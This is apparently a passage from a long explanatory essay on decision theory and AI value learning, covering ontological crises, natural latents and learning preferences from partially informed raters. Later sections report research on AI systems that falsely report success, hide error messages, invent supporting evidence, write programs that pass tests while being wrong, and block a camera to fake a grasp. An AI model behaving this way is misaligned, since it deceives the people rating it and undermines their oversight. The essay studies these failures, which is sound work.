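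Treating acts as propositions also means that an act can be evidence about things it does not cause. Broome describes two twins who think alike and must each act nicely or nastily, without either influencing the other. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose you expect your twin to match you with probability 0.9. "I act nicely" then has desirability 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and "I act nastily" has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet whatever your twin does, you would get more by being nasty. Broome concludes that the theory ranks propositions by how glad you should be to learn they are true, and that the act ranked highest may not be the one you should do. Herrmann and colleagues point out that the framework does not require choosing the most desirable act, since one can add a rule that counts only an act's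 effects.

### Mongin and Baccelli's criticism

Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, question whether the Jeffrey-Bolker theory can serve as a foundation for decision theory. They accept that Savage's definitions of states, consequences and acts don't quite match common sense, but deny that removing the distinctions solves the problem of defining them. They also find the theory's assumptions more restrictive than its supporters suggest. Bolker's set of propositions must be infinitely divisible and meet a further mathematical condition, and essentially only one structure does both. Savage's theory also needs infinitely many states, but other authors have proved similar theorems for finite sets. The known finite versions of Bolker's theorem do not establish how far preferences determine the probabilities and desirabilities.

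The averaging axiom excludes any event with probability 0. If B had probability 0, "A or B" would be exactly as desirable as A, but the axiom says its desirability must lie strictly between those of A and B. According to Herrmann and colleagues, austerity requires leaving such events out. Mongin and Baccelli object that these events matter in game theory, where a player may avoid a move because of how her opponent would respond, even though she is certain that neither the move nor the response will happen.

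Their most important criticism for the study of values is that the theory does not separate what an agent believes from what it wants. With V set to 0 for certainty, Bolker's theorem allows anyone to replace P and V with

P′ = P·(cV + 1) and V′ = aV/(cV + 1),

for any a above 0 and any c that keeps cV + 1 positive for every proposition. Take the earlier numbers, with a = 1 and c = 0.1, and suppose that no proposition has a desirability as low as −10. The new numbers could belong to your friend's brother.

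| | Your probability | Your desirability | His probability | His desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well at home | 0.3 | 10 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Well abroad | 0.2 | 5 | 0.3 | 3⅓ |
| Ill | 0.5 | −8 | 0.1 | −40 |

Suppose two people rank every proposition about a woman they know in the same order, including combinations such as "she is well abroad or ill". The first thinks she is equally likely to be ill or well, while the second is 90% sure that she is well and dreads her illness far more than the first does. Savage's theory would distinguish the two people by their preferences among gambles, including impossible gambles that a more austere theory excludes, but only by assuming that the value of a consequence never depends on the state of the world.

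The probabilities become unique if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, but Mongin and Baccelli find that condition artificial. Joyce's remedy is to use the agent's judgements about which propositions are more probable, as well as the agent's preferences. Mongin and Baccelli reply that this abandons the main tradition in decision theory, which derives beliefs from preferences alone. Their objection has less force for anyone who already accepts what people feel and say as evidence about their values.

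### What the framework settles about levels

If desirability attaches to events, no level of description has to be basic. "She is well" can have a value even if the agent has no idea what health consists of, and even if physics never reaches a final list of particles. A person who values coarsely described outcomes need not have a utility function over complete worlds that those values approximate. But her coarse values depend on her beliefs about the details. The values in a function over complete worlds don't depend on those beliefs, but the function is too detailed for anyone to use.

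Both frameworks are compatible with the observation-grounded account, because neither determines which propositions an agent has or which distinctions it cares about. Demski's essay says only that agents infer tables and quarks from experience, and a table is not an experience, though one reader, Ben Pace, took the essay to mean that his beliefs are about his own experiences and thoughts. Within the framework, the observation-grounded account requires "the letter is cheerful and she is well" and "the letter is cheerful and she is ill" to be equally desirable to you if you will never learn anything more about her.

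## What happens to values when the model of the world changes

Kosoy objected to tying preferences to the best current physics because physicists may revise it. Values stated in everyday terms can have the same problem. If you value something in your model of the world and a better model doesn't include it, your utility function no longer has its input.

An agent's ontology is the kinds of things that exist according to its model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for a change of ontology that leaves the agent's goal undefined. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move. If it switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer basic and may not appear at all. The agent then predicts better but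 can't score the outcomes it predicts against its goal.

One advantage of defining values over observations is that the possible sequences of sensor readings stay the same when an agent changes its theory. An agent like AIXI, which values one part of its input, therefore never has an ontological crisis. De Blanc still finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal only stands in for what designers want. The possible observations can also change. If somebody replaces a robot's camera, a utility function over the old camera's images no longer has any input.

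### The ghosts of your ancestors

The ghosts in Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* are the extreme case, because what someone values turns out not to exist. This seems harmless at first, since ghosts that don't exist can't be unhappy.

Demski makes the case harder in his own essay on *The Pointers Problem*. Suppose that you and almost everyone you know try to keep your ancestors' ghosts happy, and that the ghosts are your reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering your relatives. Then you learn that there are no ghosts. Demski describes three ways you might react:

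- You drop the explanations and keep the values, so you still think lying is wrong.
- You drop every value you had explained by ghosts. You still enjoy beauty, dancing and physical pleasure, but you no longer care much about truth or family.
- You go through your values one by one, keeping those you would have come to hold anyway and dropping those that the belief in ghosts had distorted.

Each reaction gives you a usable utility function for a world without ghosts, but the old function doesn't tell you which to choose. If you had always thought that ghosts might not exist and knew what you would want in that case, an AI that understood you well enough could work out your new preferences. Demski therefore adds that you don't trust your own reaction. You know you would eventually settle on something, but you would first want to think carefully about how a wiser version of you would respond.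 An AI that predicted your first reaction and acted on it would be ignoring that wish.

Few people's values depend so heavily on one belief. Someone who protects her children to please the ghosts probably also loves them, and that love doesn't depend on her belief in ghosts. But a smaller version of the problem arises whenever something people value turns out to be different from what they thought.

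### Matching states by what they predict

De Blanc's own solution is to build a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. If U is the old utility function, a new state s gets the utility U(φ(s)). This has the same form as v(p(w)), except that de Blanc computes φ from the two models, while someone had to supply p.

His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the hidden state changes probabilistically, and the new state produces an observation. For each state in the new model, φ assigns a probability to every state in the old one. A second map, which de Blanc writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse, assigns probabilities to the new model's states for each old state.

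A computer searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total error on two tests. In the first test, it translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the prediction back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. In the second test, a state and its translation should give the same predicted observations. De Blanc runs both tests in both directions. He measures error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree. If the right answer is certain and the translation gives it probability p, the error in bits is −log₂ p, so a probability of 1/2 gives an error of one bit.

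In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. He ran the search ten times from random starting points and kept the best map.

| New cell | Old cell it maps to | New utility if the goal was old cell 4 (the right end) | New utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
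|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, which seems correct. The last column shows the result for an agent that wanted to stand one step short of that end.

The map can't be perfect, because the new corridor has five cells and the old one has four. If the agent steps right from the middle cell, new cell 3, it reaches new cell 4. In the old model, it starts in cell 2 or 3 with about even odds, so the step takes it to cell 3 or 4. Old cell 4 translates back to new cell 5. Old cell 3 translates back to new cell 4 with probability 0.715, and otherwise nearly always to new cell 3. The translation therefore gives new cell 4, the correct result, a probability of only about 0.5 × 0.715 = 0.36, an error of about 1.5 bits.

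De Blanc mentions that one might, with some stretching, expect the agent to stop one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than it thought. Stopping there would be correct if the agent wanted to stand exactly three steps from the left-hand wall. In the old model, that cell is also the right end, so both goals give the same utility function. De Blanc's method therefore sends the agent to the right end whichever goal it had.

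The method also ignores labels and uses only the structure of the models, so it can't distinguish two states that have the same structure. Suppose a sealed box contains a coin that never affects anything the agent observes, and the agent wants it to be heads up. A map that swaps heads and tails preserves every prediction, so it has no more error than the correct map. After the translation, the agent might want tails.

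Another weakness is that φ has to map every new state onto the old model. Suppose you used to think that contented ghosts brought calm weather and angry ghosts brought storms. Your new model has calm and stormy weather but no ghosts. The map that best preserves your predictions sends calm weather to contented ghosts, so if you wanted the ghosts to be contented, you end up wanting calm weather for its own sake. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models.

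### Finding what plays the old role

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that when something you value, X, turns out to consist of something unexpected, Y, you should by default feel about Y as you felt about X.

Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth in the outside world, not just the feeling of being warm. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Someone who pictures particles bumping into one another gets no cosy feeling, and may conclude that the universe contains no real warmth. Yudkowsky replies that this conclusion adds to the physics a value judgement that only basic things can be valuable. There is still heat in warm water, and someone who preferred warm summers to cold winters can go on preferring them.

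Yudkowsky recommends the rule but doesn't claim that consistency requires it. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth is consistent, and so is one that values the motion of particles. He addresses the rule to people who are still confused and probably don't want to resolve their confusion by valuing nothing.

One reader objected that heat as we experience it is basic, and that the motion of particles is only a model of it. The reader noted that theories of heat keep changing while the experience stays the same, which would make experience the stable object of value. But the people in the example wanted the world itself to be warm.

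The rule is harder to apply when people have built a moral theory on a false model. Suppose they believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and decided that caloric made warmth good. Looking for the thing most like caloric might lead them to value electricity. Yudkowsky suggests that they go back to the feelings about warmth they had before the theory and attach those to the new physics. Similarly, someone who thought that goodness was whatever God wants, and then lost their faith, could return to the moral feelings that had made the theory attractive. Demski's third reaction to the missing ghosts is similar.

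It is unclear how far back to go in undoing values that developed from false beliefs. Yudkowsky notes that the belief that God created and loved all people equally seems to have helped opposition to slavery develop. Someone who thinks this theology is false and discards every value with a factual mistake in its history might also lose the belief in equal rights. Yudkowsky lists several policies, from keeping moral theories wherever possible to keeping only the feelings that came before them, but does not choose among them.

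Sometimes a concept in the old model corresponds to more than one thing in the new one. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers together with the heat of a fireplace, they would learn from physics that these were two different things. They could go on valuing both, or decide that they had only cared about one. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term "model splintering" for cases like this, where concepts that work well in one model break down in another. Something like this happened to the concept of death. A person's heartbeat, breathing and brain function used to stop at nearly the same time. Once doctors could use ventilators to keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working, people had to decide which of these mattered, and their earlier use of the word "dead" did not settle it.

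A new model of the world can also remove a distinction that the old one made. Suppose someone would happily travel by teleporter but would refuse to enter a machine that scanned her body, destroyed it and built a copy elsewhere. If she learns that any teleporter would have to work that way, her old utility function assigns two different utilities to the same event.

### Variables that other models must contain

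The repairs described so far start after a model has changed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask which variables an agent could choose in advance, knowing they would translate into any of a wide range of other models.

Take two agents, Alice and Bob, and two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but they may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ:

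P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The other is redundancy, which means that either part is enough to determine Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium. You can work out its temperature very precisely from the detailed state of either of two well-separated chunks of the gas. Once you know the temperature, learning more about one chunk tells you almost nothing about the other. The temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

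Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural Λ is always a function of Bob's latent variable, as long as Bob's variable also meets the mediation condition. When Bob's variable is held fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. The value of Bob's variable therefore determines the value of Λ.

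They also prove the converse, that if Alice's variable meets the mediation condition, she has this guarantee only if the variable is natural. Bob might use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know X₁. Alice's variable is then a function of his only if we can work it out from X₁ alone. The same argument applies to X₂, so we must be able to work out Alice's variable from either one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

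Your friend's letters show how the approximate version works. Suppose she stays either well or ill while she sends you two letters, and each letter independently reports her health correctly with probability 0.8. Her health explains why the letters tend to agree, so it meets the mediation condition. It fails the redundancy condition, because reading one letter leaves you with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about her health, down from 1 bit. Someone who believed only in letters could use the first letter as his latent variable. He would predict the letters as well as you do, but you could infer her health from his variable with only 80% accuracy.

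Now suppose she sends 50 letters, and let X₁ be the first 25 and X₂ the rest. The majority of each batch is right more than 99.9% of the time, so one batch leaves less than 0.005 bits of uncertainty about whether she is well. Wentworth and Lorell show that the uncertainty remaining after translation is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. Here that bound is about 0.01 bits. So if someone makes the same predictions about the letters as you do, and their latent variable makes the two batches independent, that variable almost settles whether she is well, even if they believe only in letters.

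The result depends on the probabilities you and the other person share, which apply only when the letters are honest. It no longer holds if you bribe the postman, so it does not make her health a fact about letters.

The theorem has other limits as a repair. It assumes that the two models make the same predictions, so it doesn't apply to an agent moving between the two corridor models, whose predictions differ. Sometimes no natural latent exists, even approximately. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed with certainty from each part, and the parts are independent once we know it. Many things that people value leave too little evidence to be computed this way. For example, the plaque with your name on it and the happiness of the colonists who can never send a message would fail this redundancy condition for anything you could observe.

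Even a perfect translation carries over only information. If you could have read the ghosts' mood from either the weather or the harvest alone, and that mood accounted for all of the connection between the two, it would have been a natural latent. Your new model would then contain a matching variable, perhaps whether it was a good year for farming. You could translate "the ghosts are happy" into "it is a good year" without losing any predictive power and still not care about good years the way you cared about your ancestors.

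Wentworth and Lorell give some evidence that concepts often match in practice. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests they have mostly worked out the candidates for its meaning before they hear it. Researchers have also found what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks, and similar representations in different networks. This makes it plausible that many everyday values would survive a change of model, though someone would still have to match the old model's variables to the new one's.

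### Valuing computations

Another approach is to choose a domain that every physical theory shares. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define utility over the computations that the universe runs. Two theories may differ on whether the world consists of particles or fields, but a given computer program is the same under both.

The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy explained in episode 14 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety research. Infra-Bayesianism is a framework for analysing agents that cannot assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. Such an agent uses a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its worst expected result across the set.

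In Kosoy and Appel's version, each hypothesis has its own set of possible physical states. They consider but reject giving every hypothesis a map, much like de Blanc's φ, from its physical states to the things the agent values. Once a hypothesis includes such a map, it takes little extra description to make the laws of physics depend on the valued things. An agent that favours short descriptions would then take seriously the hypothesis that a constant of physics doubles if all the paperclips are red.

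They instead use the bridge transform, a mathematical operation that takes a hypothesis about physics and programs and determines which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if a different output from the program would require different physical facts. A calculator that multiplies 7 by 9 and shows 63 runs that multiplication, but a stone that happens to weigh 63 grams does not. For an agent that values diamonds, the relevant programs are simulations of the physics that defines diamonds.

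On this theory, an agent that values happy ghosts can still apply its values after discovering that there are no ghosts. If a happy ghost is a kind of program and nothing in the universe runs it, the score is zero, but the agent would have a reason to build a computer that runs it. Likewise, a sufficiently exact simulation of your friend in good health would count as much as your friend. People who refuse the experience machine to stay with their actual friends would probably not accept that as a description of what they value.

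The best-known objection concerns a restriction called the monotonicity principle. In the original theory, an agent that thinks the universe might run certain programs must also think it might run those programs and more. This has a strange result when the agent judges by the worst case. Suppose a happy life is worth 1, a life of suffering is worth −1, and no life is worth 0.

| Choice | What the agent considers possible | Worst case |
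|---|---|---|
| Create a happy person | The happy life runs | 1 |
| Don't create the happy person | The happy life doesn't run, or runs anyway | 0 |
| Create a suffering person | The life of suffering runs | −1 |
| Don't create the suffering person | The life of suffering doesn't run, or runs anyway | −1 |

The agent has a reason to create the happy person but no reason to avoid creating the suffering one. In general, it acts as if no event had negative value. This conflicts with most people's view that causing suffering is bad, and Kosoy herself has called the conflict the strongest objection to the theory. She wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. People also disagree about what causes the problem, because a similar restriction follows from infra-Bayesianism without the physicalism, given some extra assumptions.

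A later version of the theory excludes possibilities in which the universe runs more programs than the physics requires. The worst case of not creating the suffering person is then 0, so the agent has a reason not to create that person. This removes the restriction, but a designer still has to specify which programs matter. To include your friend's health, the designer would need a definition of it precise enough to run on a computer, and nobody has one.

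### Trusting an estimate you do not understand

Demski doubts that translating between models is quite the right aim. His example is depression, which people talk about as one hidden condition that causes a range of symptoms. Many psychologists instead think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another, as when poor sleep worsens mood and low mood disturbs sleep. In the example, people want to eliminate depression but cannot understand the second model, while an AI uses only the second model and has no variable for depression.

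An AI meant to cure depression should not just convince people that depression was cured. If it adopted people's model of the world, it would also make their mistakes. Translating their values into its own model might help, but there may be no good translation. In that case, Demski would want the AI to fail gracefully rather than act on the best of several bad translations.

He proposes that the AI should use a model whose estimates, according to people's own beliefs, track the truth about depression. Suppose a psychiatrist has won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. You might trust her judgement of how depressed someone is more than your own, even if you could not follow her theory. You would believe that her estimate correlates with the person's actual condition. A correlation between her estimate and yours would be the wrong target, because she could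 achieve it by misleading you.

This lets people benefit from a model they cannot understand, but only if they have some idea what makes one estimate better than another. Demski accepts that hidden variables may not exist objectively, so people partly decide what counts as tracking them. They can do this for depression, because they can see whether patients sleep, work and enjoy things again. But once you stop believing in ghosts, you no longer think any estimate of the ghosts' happiness could be accurate. Demski says you then need philosophical help to work out how to change your mind.

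## Learning preferences from people who see only part of an outcome

Demski's proposal depends on people judging whether someone else's estimate tracks what they care about. AI companies already collect many similar judgements. They show people, known as raters, two outputs, ask which is better, and train the system on the answers. Raters often see only part of what the system did.

### From choices to numbers

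Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers have used versions of it to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It relies on a preference model, which predicts which outcomes a person prefers. The usual preference model gives each outcome A a value V(A) and assumes that a rater picks A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B)))).

The number β measures how reliably raters pick the better outcome. With β = 1, a rater choosing between outcomes A and B picks A 50% of the time if the two are equally valuable, 73% of the time if A's value is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3.

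To fit the model, a computer adjusts the values until they make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters chose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and B over C in 73 of 100, the best fit gives A a value about 1 higher than B's, and B a value about 1 higher than C's. The model predicts that raters would choose A over C about 88% of the time, even if nobody has made that comparison. The developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that get high values from the preference model.

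In principle, this works when raters see everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from a theorem that enough choices of this kind determine the value of every outcome, apart from a constant added to all the values, which doesn't affect what the system should do. But raters seldom see everything. For example, someone can rate an answer from ChatGPT without seeing the web pages it drew on.

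A rater who sees only an observation o, such as a report or a log file, has to judge the outcome by what she believes lies behind it. Lang and colleagues therefore replace V(A) in the formula with an expected value:

E(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) · V(s)

Here B(s | o) is the rater's degree of belief that s is what happened. Her choices now depend only on differences in E. Even unlimited comparisons reveal only the average value of the outcomes she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The value of the outcome that occurred may be quite different. A standard preference model leaves out B, so it treats E(o) as the value of what happened.

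### Two systems that report on their work

Suppose a company compares two systems that carry out tasks. The honest system finishes 70% of its tasks and reports its failures. The other finishes 60% and always reports success. A finished task is worth 1 and an unfinished one 0, but raters see only the reports.

Raters who trust the reports give the honest system an average score of 0.7 and the second system 1.0. Raters who know the second system's habit learn nothing from its reports, so they score each one 0.6, the share of tasks the system finishes. With β = 5, a trusting rater choosing between the systems would pick the second about 82% of the time, and a rater who knows its habit would pick the honest one about 62% of the time.

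Other raters might know that some reports are false without knowing which system wrote which report. If each system does 100 tasks, these raters see 170 reports of success, of which 130 are true, so they give every report of success a score of 130/170, or about 0.76.

| What raters believe | Score for the honest system | Score for the other system |
|---|---|---|
| Every report is true | 0.70 | 1.00 |
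| A report of success is true 76% of the time | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Each system has its own habits, which they know | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The raters in the middle row are right about the reports as a whole, and their two scores average 0.65, the true average. They still favour the wrong system, because the false reports lead them to undervalue the honest system's true ones.

All three groups want the same thing, finished tasks, but a preference model that ignored their beliefs would attribute different values to them. What the model learns therefore depends on what the raters believe about the system they are rating. Choices between gifts and bets mixed belief with value in the same way.

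Lang and colleagues note that if raters knew exactly how a system behaves and reasoned perfectly, their scores would be right on average. Such raters could work out the system's expected performance without any reports. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. It is especially hard to achieve during training, because the system keeps changing and may no longer behave as raters have learned to expect.

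### Ranking worlds from pictures

*The Pointers Problem* opens with an example in which an AI tries to learn what Wentworth wants by showing him pictures from different possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. Unless the AI already knows that this matters, it has no reason to point it out. He probably won't notice, so he ranks this world about as high as a similar world without the genocide.

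If both worlds produce the same pictures, E is the same for both, so a rater picks each half the time and the fitted values are equal, however much the rater abhors genocide. This is true even if the rater suspects that some worlds hide atrocities, because the suspicion lowers both worlds' scores by the same amount.

The AI might sometimes happen to include pictures of mass graves, most likely from news broadcasts. Wentworth would rank those worlds low, but the AI might conclude that he prefers mass killings to stay out of the news. If it then searched for the worlds with the highest scores, it could find ones where the killings continued and nobody reported them. The rater's observations would be misleading, possibly without the AI intending it, whereas an agent in a delusion box corrupts its own observations.

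Wentworth argues that having people rank the AI's possible actions, instead of pictures of the results, would work if they reasoned perfectly, had accurate models of the world, and knew where each action fitted into those models. But real people can't foresee all the effects of an action, and their models may be wrong about the effects they do foresee. Some actions may not fit their models at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's model of the world.

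### Hiding failures and paying to look good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* appears to be the first formal treatment of this problem, since earlier theoretical work on learning from human feedback assumed that raters saw everything. Lang and colleagues compare the system that looks best to raters with the system that really is best, and define two ways the first can go wrong.

In deceptive inflation, the system looks better and raters overestimate it by more. The second system in the example does this. Raters who trust reports overestimate it by 0.4 and the honest system by 0, and they give the second system the higher score.

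In overjustification, the system does worse to stop raters from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting planning, but uses the whole hour to show how much work was done.

Their theorem covers cases where what happens fully determines what raters see. Suppose one system is best by the raters' estimates but not in fact, and another is best in fact but not by the raters' estimates. The first system must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. Its estimated value is higher and its true value is lower, so the gap between them (estimated minus true) is larger. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the first system must have a higher average overestimate,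 a lower average underestimate or both.

The type of failure depends on how suspicious the raters are. In one of the paper's examples, a system has to install two programs and can suppress error messages. Raters see only a log of what it did. If the second program doesn't appear in the log, a rater can't tell whether the system never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. A rater who is not suspicious enough scores this log higher than one that shows an error, and the system learns to hide its errors.

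In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the system produces a long log, which raters would rather not read. Suppose the installation always works when the system attempts it, and is worth 1 with a short log and 0.8 with a long one. Skipping the installation is worth 0. A rater who sees a short log thinks there is a 50% chance that the system skipped the installation, so she scores it 0.5. A long log proves that the system did the installation, so she scores it 0.8. The system therefore learns to produce long logs, although the raters would be better off with short ones. In the first example, more suspicious raters would have caught the system hiding its errors, but here the raters' suspicion causes the problem.

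### What remains ambiguous

Lang and colleagues next ask what a learning system could infer if it were given raters' exact beliefs after each observation. Such a system would not wrongly treat E(o) as the value of the outcome. But it still might not be able to determine V, because different value functions can have the same expected values.

Suppose raters know the second system's habit and score its reports of success at 0.6, on a scale where an admitted failure is worth 0. They may value a finished task at 1 and an unfinished task reported as finished at 0, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. But they would give the same score if they valued the finished task at 0 and the false report at 1.5, since 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. A system trained on the second set of values would try to leave tasks unfinished and lie about them.

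The paper's main theorem on this question shows that, given the raters' beliefs, their choices determine V except for an added constant and any added function V′ that meets two conditions. V′ must have an expected value of zero after every observation, so that adding it to V changes no choice, and it must be a possible sum of rewards for the individual steps of an outcome. In the example, V′ is −1 for a finished task and 1.5 for a false report, so its expected value is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.

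Including the honest system removes this ambiguity. Its reports of success are always true, so if raters give such a report a value of 1, a finished task must be worth 1 (assuming raters don't mind which system did it). The false report must then be worth 0. In general, the ambiguity disappears when raters see enough different observations that no nonzero V′ averages to zero after every observation.

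In the example with suppressed errors, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the system was set to hide errors, so the raters' choices determine only the average of the two values. Even with a perfect model of the raters' beliefs, the learner could assign a very high value to succeeding with the errors hidden, and so train a system to hide them. The example with long logs has no ambiguity.

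Lang and colleagues also ran small experiments with simulated raters on four versions of these examples. A standard learner never found the best behaviour, while one that knew the raters' beliefs found it in three of the four versions. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

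The greater difficulty is finding out what raters believe. The theory assumes that raters assign a probability to every complete sequence of events, but nobody forms such beliefs about a complicated task. It also assumes that raters' mistakes follow the formula with β. Lang and colleagues accept that this assumption is false, but they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad as those that arise under it.

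### Tests with human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real people. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. Raters had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program, and earned more for correct judgements. They compared the raters' verdicts with the right answers before and after training the models on human feedback or, for programs, an automatic substitute for it.

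| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, feedback on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

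Raters approved of the trained models' work more often, but it was hardly more likely to be correct. On the questions, the models learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. On the programming task, they learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed the raters' tests and were harder to read.

These raters had the passage or the program in front of them, so they mainly lacked time. Longer or better-supported checks might have caught more of the errors, and the models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. But the models misled raters without being instructed to, because an answer could look right without being right. There is a similar gap between score and task in the June 2026 estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, which depends on how METR, the organisation that evaluated the model, scores cheating. That gap does not reveal what a model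 values.

### Modelling what raters believe

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make the theory more realistic. They suppose that a rater thinks about a few features of an outcome, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball, instead of every detail. An outcome's value is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the rater likes it. The rater's score applies the same weights to the features she believes are present.

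The robot hand example comes from a real experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes got approval by stopping between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to grasp the ball. A standard preference model would treat this approval as a preference for the hand stopping in front of the ball. If the model also included the raters' belief that they had seen a grasp, it could attribute their approval to grasping.

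Ratings of that video show that raters like grasping, but they don't show how raters feel about a hand that only blocks the view. To learn that, the learner needs another video, perhaps from the side, in which raters can tell that the hand has missed. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features that raters believe they see in the observations. Raters can be wrong about individual videos, as long as their beliefs across all the videos cover the features that matter.

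The learner also doesn't need the raters' exact list of features. It can use a different list if a linear translation between the two agrees with what raters believe about each observation, and if the ambiguity also disappears under the new list. Lang and Forré suggest looking for such features inside large AI models. They report no experiments, so it is unknown whether this would work with real raters.

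A related problem arises when the learner, rather than the person, has only partial information. According to *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), a system that talks to a user observes text and clicks, but not the user's beliefs, goals or mood. A preference model that scores only the latest observation can't distinguish two users who typed the same words for different reasons. The paper's learner instead estimates the hidden state from the whole history and computes rewards from that estimate, as Hibbard proposed for agents in general.

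### When showing people less helps them

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that a safety rule forbidding AI systems from ever reducing what people can see would sometimes stop them from helping. In an assistance game, a person and an AI have the same utility function, but only the person knows what it is. The AI interferes with observations if it chooses an action that gives the person less information than another available action with the same effects on the world and on immediate reward.

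An AI with the right goal often has good reason to reveal its failures. Suppose it installs software for a user, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, she can't tell whether it worked, and running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the AI turns on logging, she can run the experiment only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. An AI that shares her utility function therefore turns on logging, while one trained on her ratings might learn to hide the errors.

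But the AI may know something it has no other way to tell her. In another example, a person is choosing one of ten versions of a program from a list, and only the AI knows which will work on her machine. It removes the ones that won't, so whichever she picks will work.

The AI may also interfere to learn what she wants. Suppose it will later have to choose a computer for her and needs to know whether she prefers one built for graphics processing or one built for general use. Both computers now on offer are for general use, so her choice would reveal only a minor preference about brands. If the AI makes one of them look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals which type she prefers. This requires misleading her, and it would be unnecessary if she could tell the AI her preference.

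Interference can also prevent mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual says which is better and by how much, and a short summary says only which is better. If she errs according to the formula above with β = 1, she averages 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. She is less careful when she learns from the manual that little is at stake, and she loses more from this than she gains from being more careful when the stakes are high.

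Whether an action takes information away from a person depends on what she knows about the AI. If she knows that it removes exactly the versions that won't work, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that a person and an AI can both act optimally without the AI's policy as a whole reducing information in this sense. They also prove that someone who knows the AI's policy can form accurate beliefs even when the AI interferes, though she may be less certain. The raters who knew the second system's habit were in the same position.

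The proofs concern an AI that is already trying to do what the person wants. They don't show how to train one from ratings, or how an ordinary user would learn its policy.

### Training on what a model knows

Raters would need to know less about a system's habits if they could ask it what had happened and get a true answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the problem of getting such answers. The aim is to train a system using what its own model of the world contains, as well as what a rater can see.

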